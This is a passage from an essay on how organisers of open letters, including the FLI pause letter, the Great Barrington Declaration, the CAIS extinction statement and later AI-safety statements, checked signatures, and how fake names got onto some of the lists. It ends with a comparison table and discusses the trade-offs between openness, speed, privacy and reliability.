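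Like FLI, the organisers wanted many signatures and famous names, and they accepted signatures from the public. But one of two organisers read each name before it went on the website, and if they were unsure, they consulted the other or thought it over first. They looked at new entries only every hour or two, so names appeared in batches through the day. One of them later wrote that the checks had kept a number of fake names off the list. That is an organiser's view of their own work, but nobody seems to have reported a false name on the petition.

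The two organisers probably did little research on most signers. Checking 7,500 names would have taken 250 hours at two minutes each, or about ten hours at five seconds each, which is long enough to read an entry and notice something odd. Five seconds would have been enough to catch Xi Jinping, Ja Rule and Rahul Ligma on the pause letter. A reader who knew the field would also have hesitated over Altman and LeCun. Gates is the hardest of the six to catch, because his entry might have looked entirely normal.

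The organiser who described this method recommended it to FLI on LessWrong when the false names were discovered, and offered to help. They thought FLI should also check the email addresses of prominent signatories, which they expected to delay those names by 6 to 48 hours. This check would probably have caught the false Gates signature too. It would also have kept some genuine late signatories off the list when the first news reports came out, but reporters had plenty of other names to choose from.

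FLI had a harder job, because the pause letter was likely to attract more pranksters than a petition about a blogger, and far more people signed it. Still, at five seconds each, reading all 50,000 signatures that Struckman and Kupiec reported would have taken only about 70 hours.

### Joke doctors on the Great Barrington Declaration

The *Great Barrington Declaration* of October 2020 opposed Covid lockdowns. It argued that governments should protect vulnerable people and let the virus spread among everyone else until the population reached herd immunity. Anyone could sign, and the website listed medical practitioners separately from the general public.

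Sky News found that people could join the medical list by ticking a box and entering a name. Its report, which the blog Joe.My.God. quoted in *WH Backs Herd Immunity Statement Signed By Such Notables As Drs. Johnny* (2020), identified dozens of fake names, including Dr Person Fakename and Dr Johnny Bananas, a "Dr of Hard Sums". The Independent also reported dozens, among them a Dr Brian Blessed, whose specialities included "Booming Laughter". The real Brian Blessed is an actor known for his loud voice. The Medical Republic's *Herd immunity letter signed by fake doctors* reported that at least seven people signed as Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients.

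The Medical Republic also mentioned 18 self-declared homeopaths on the medical list. They may well have been real people signing under their own names. If so, an identity check would not have removed them, and the organisers would have needed to check qualifications as well.

The joke names made almost no difference to the total. The Sunday Post's *Fake names counted as legitimate signatures on controversial herd immunity open letter* reported that the declaration claimed more than 175,000 signatures, and a hundred fakes would be less than 0.1% of that. But if the organisers had not noticed Dr Person Fakename, they were unlikely to have noticed an invented doctor with an ordinary name. In a post that the Washington Examiner reproduced, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed said he had signed as a professor called "Mad Scientist" with a fake Harvard doctorate.

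Phillip Magness, of the think tank that sponsored the declaration, told the Examiner that opponents were submitting joke names. FLI later blamed malice too. Both were probably right about some of the people responsible.

Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor of medicine who co-wrote the declaration, gave a better defence when he told reporters that he and his colleagues did not have the resources to audit every signature. At two minutes per name, checking 175,000 signatures would have taken more than 5,800 hours. But the organisers could have deleted obvious fakes such as "Dr Person Fakename" without a full audit. They could have read just the names on the medical list, where a fake did the most harm, and sent everyone an automatic confirmation email.

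Days after the fake names were first reported, two administration officials still cited the declaration on a call that the White House had arranged, according to The Daily Beast's *White House Cites Herd Immunity Petition Signed by Fake Experts*. The officials may have already favoured the policy and wanted a document to point to, so this is weak evidence of how the fake names affected people who were undecided.

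The problem predated 2020. The Grantham Research Institute, a climate research centre at the London School of Economics, compared the declaration to the Oregon Petition, an American campaign that disputed the dangers of global warming. Critics had mocked that petition because the names on it included a Spice Girl and fictional doctors from the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. The risk was well known by March 2023, whether or not anyone at FLI remembered these cases.

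### The extinction statement and its emailed links

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI on 30 May 2023, nine weeks after the pause letter. More than 350 people had signed, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. CAIS wanted signatures from AI experts and other notable people. The page for its *Statement on AI Risk* had a form, but CAIS chose which of the people who filled it in to list. It thought the statement would carry more authority if every name met a standard.

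In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said it had verified signatories by email confirmation or personal contact. The email system, which CAIS built before the launch, required signers to click a link sent to a work address. If CAIS could not tell whether an address belonged to the person named, its staff investigated the entry further. Anyone who clicked an expired link got a CAIS page asking them to try again, because the check was important for "signatory integrity".

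No false names seem to have come to light, but the checks annoyed some supporters. One complained in an online discussion that CAIS had added no new names since at least the day before the announcement. This supporter had asked well-known people to sign, and those people could not find their names on the list. Someone had already told this supporter that the signatories were impressive but the organisation seemed untrustworthy. Slow checking can therefore also reduce trust in an organiser, though among far fewer people than a false signature from Bill Gates would.

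A person helping CAIS replied that a team was working around the clock and should finish within days, but accepted that CAIS could perhaps have hired more people. Some signers had missed the confirmation email, so CAIS made it more noticeable and added a note to the form telling people to expect it. This makes it more likely that many of the signatures missing from FLI's total came from real people who never clicked a confirmation link.

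It seems likely that the false names on the pause letter encouraged CAIS to be strict, but there is no direct evidence. The names had been in the news two months earlier, and Bengio signed both texts. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Fortune that the statement was short because people might object to small details in a longer one. FLI had met such objections, but Hendrycks does not seem to have said publicly that either the wording or the checks were a response to the pause letter. Email confirmation was also a common precaution that CAIS might have used anyway.

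CAIS also had far fewer signatures to check. Checking 350 names at ten minutes each takes about 58 hours, so a team of six could verify them all directly in under two days. FLI could have published a similar list of invited signatories first, then opened the letter to the public once its checks were working.

### FLI's own statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had strict rules for signatures by October 2025, when it launched a much bigger list for its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Anyone can sign, but FLI now applies email, filter and staff checks to every name it publishes.

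The rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon signed, as Semafor reported in *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). So did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Akhil asked in FLI's newsletter who would have predicted Bannon and Rice on the same open letter. A reviewer looking for pranks would have found these names at least as suspicious as Altman's was in 2023, but they were genuine. FLI's "verified" mark is most useful for signatories like these.

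The statement's website also describes how OpenLetter.net, a platform funded by FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks signatories to check one another. They rate other signers based on the details and social media accounts those signers provide. One algorithm combines ratings of notability into a ranking that determines who appears at the top. Another estimates which signatures are authentic. It is based on a published method that scores people on how well others rate them and how closely their own ratings match everyone else's, then gives more weight to ratings from more reliable people.

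When signers check one another, the number of checkers grows with the number of signatures. Ordinary signers can probably spot an obviously false name, such as Dr Person Fakename, as well as any employee. But they can't know whether Bill Gates really filled in a form, and if they think he did, they will rate him as highly notable and push him up the list. A prankster with many accounts could also use them to vouch for one another. The method is therefore weakest against the plausible, famous names that caused FLI the most trouble in 2023, and those still need to be verified directly.

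No false names seem to have been reported on the statement, but the number of signatures is less clear. According to Akhil's newsletter, it passed 15,000 on the first day and later reached almost 65,000. The statement's own counter shows 71,390, while the Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 on its page of open letters. The institute has not explained the difference. The counter may come from an older copy of the page, since its total is only a little above the newsletter's later figure.

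FLI's count of 71,390 signatures includes 5,000, about 7%, from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. When plex (2025) posted the *Statement on Superintelligence* on a forum, they noted in a footnote that Ekō's version seemed to check people less and protect their privacy more. If that is right, FLI's total combines signatures checked to different standards.

### Anonymous employees on Pacing the Frontier

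In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they do not ask any company to slow down now. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement.

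*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the first day's list, contains 1,134 signatories. The pause letter had almost exactly as many when its embargo ended. The list includes 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The total had passed 1,200 by the next afternoon, and Willison later put it at 1,324.

Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 (about 24%) signed anonymously, and the list gives only their employers. At least one other person used a pseudonym. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi counted "Roon", an OpenAI employee better known by that name than by his own, among the company's key signatories.

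The organisers do not seem to have explained publicly how they confirmed that people worked where they said. The obvious method is to send a link to a company email address, but the company may be able to read its employees' email and find out who received a link. An organiser could instead accept something like a photograph of a staff badge sent from a private account, but would then hold records that could expose the anonymous signers if somebody leaked or stole them.

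No false signatures seem to have surfaced here either, perhaps not only because of the organisers' checks. Colleagues would probably notice a made-up co-worker. The companies were also paying close attention, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Any company could quickly have denied a false signature from one of its executives.

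These checks don't work for the 267 anonymous signatures, so readers have to trust the organisers completely on those. LeCun could expose the false signature on the pause letter because it had his name on it, but nobody at Meta could disown an "Anonymous" from the company if a prankster added one. Readers who ignore the anonymous signatures still have 867 names.

### Openness, speed, privacy and reliability

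The table compares the five cases with the pause letter as it was before FLI froze its list.

| Letter | Who could sign | What organisers checked | When names appeared | Signatures | Known false names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander petition, 2020 | Anyone | Read every name and looked into doubtful ones | In batches, every hour or two | 7,500 | None reported |
| Great Barrington Declaration, 2020 | Anyone; a ticked box for doctors | Apparently nothing | Apparently without review | Over 175,000 | Dozens |
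| Pause letter, before the freeze | Anyone who found the form | Apparently nothing before listing | Apparently at once | About 1,100 | At least six |
| CAIS statement, 2023 | Experts and public figures | Work email or personal contact | Within days, after checks | Over 350 at launch | None reported |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Anyone | Email, filters and staff review, with direct contact for some | After checks | 134,015 | None reported |
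| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Employees of leading AI companies | Not made public | Over 1,100 on the first day | 1,324 by August 2026 | None reported |

Only two of the six letters are known to have carried false names, and they are also the only two whose organisers apparently published entries without looking at them. Six letters are a small sample, and reporters search harder for fakes on lists they already distrust. Perhaps nobody looked closely at the other four. The pattern is still what one would expect, because the jokes reporters found would all have been obvious to anyone who read the entries before publishing them.

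An open letter can let anyone sign and still have a reasonably reliable list without much delay. The Scott Alexander petition was open to anyone, and its names usually appeared within hours. Speed and reliability conflict more for famous people, who may take a day or two to confirm that they signed, and whose names an organiser most wants to show on the first day.

FLI could still have avoided its lapses with existing methods, most of which took little effort. Even without the system FLI has now, two people reading new entries every hour on 28 March and writing to anyone famous would probably have stopped all six known false names.

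Privacy is harder to reconcile with reliability, because the details that prove who someone is can also expose them. The Leiden Declaration is a 2026 statement on AI in mathematics. According to its *Sign the Declaration* page, people can sign using an ORCID iD, an identifier for researchers, or a single-use emailed link that expires after 20 minutes. If they use ORCID, their email address is not stored and their signature links to their public profile. Anyone can register for an ORCID iD, so having one proves little by itself, but readers can judge from the profile whether it belongs to a working researcher.

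Organisers can also show readers how many signatures they have checked. *Defend Academic Freedom* (2026), an open letter against the British government's decision to bar the climate scholar Andreas Malm, accepts anonymous signatures and lists 1,999 signatures, 1,782 of them verified. FLI could have published both figures at the end of March 2023, when it had checked about 1,800 names and received more than 30,000.
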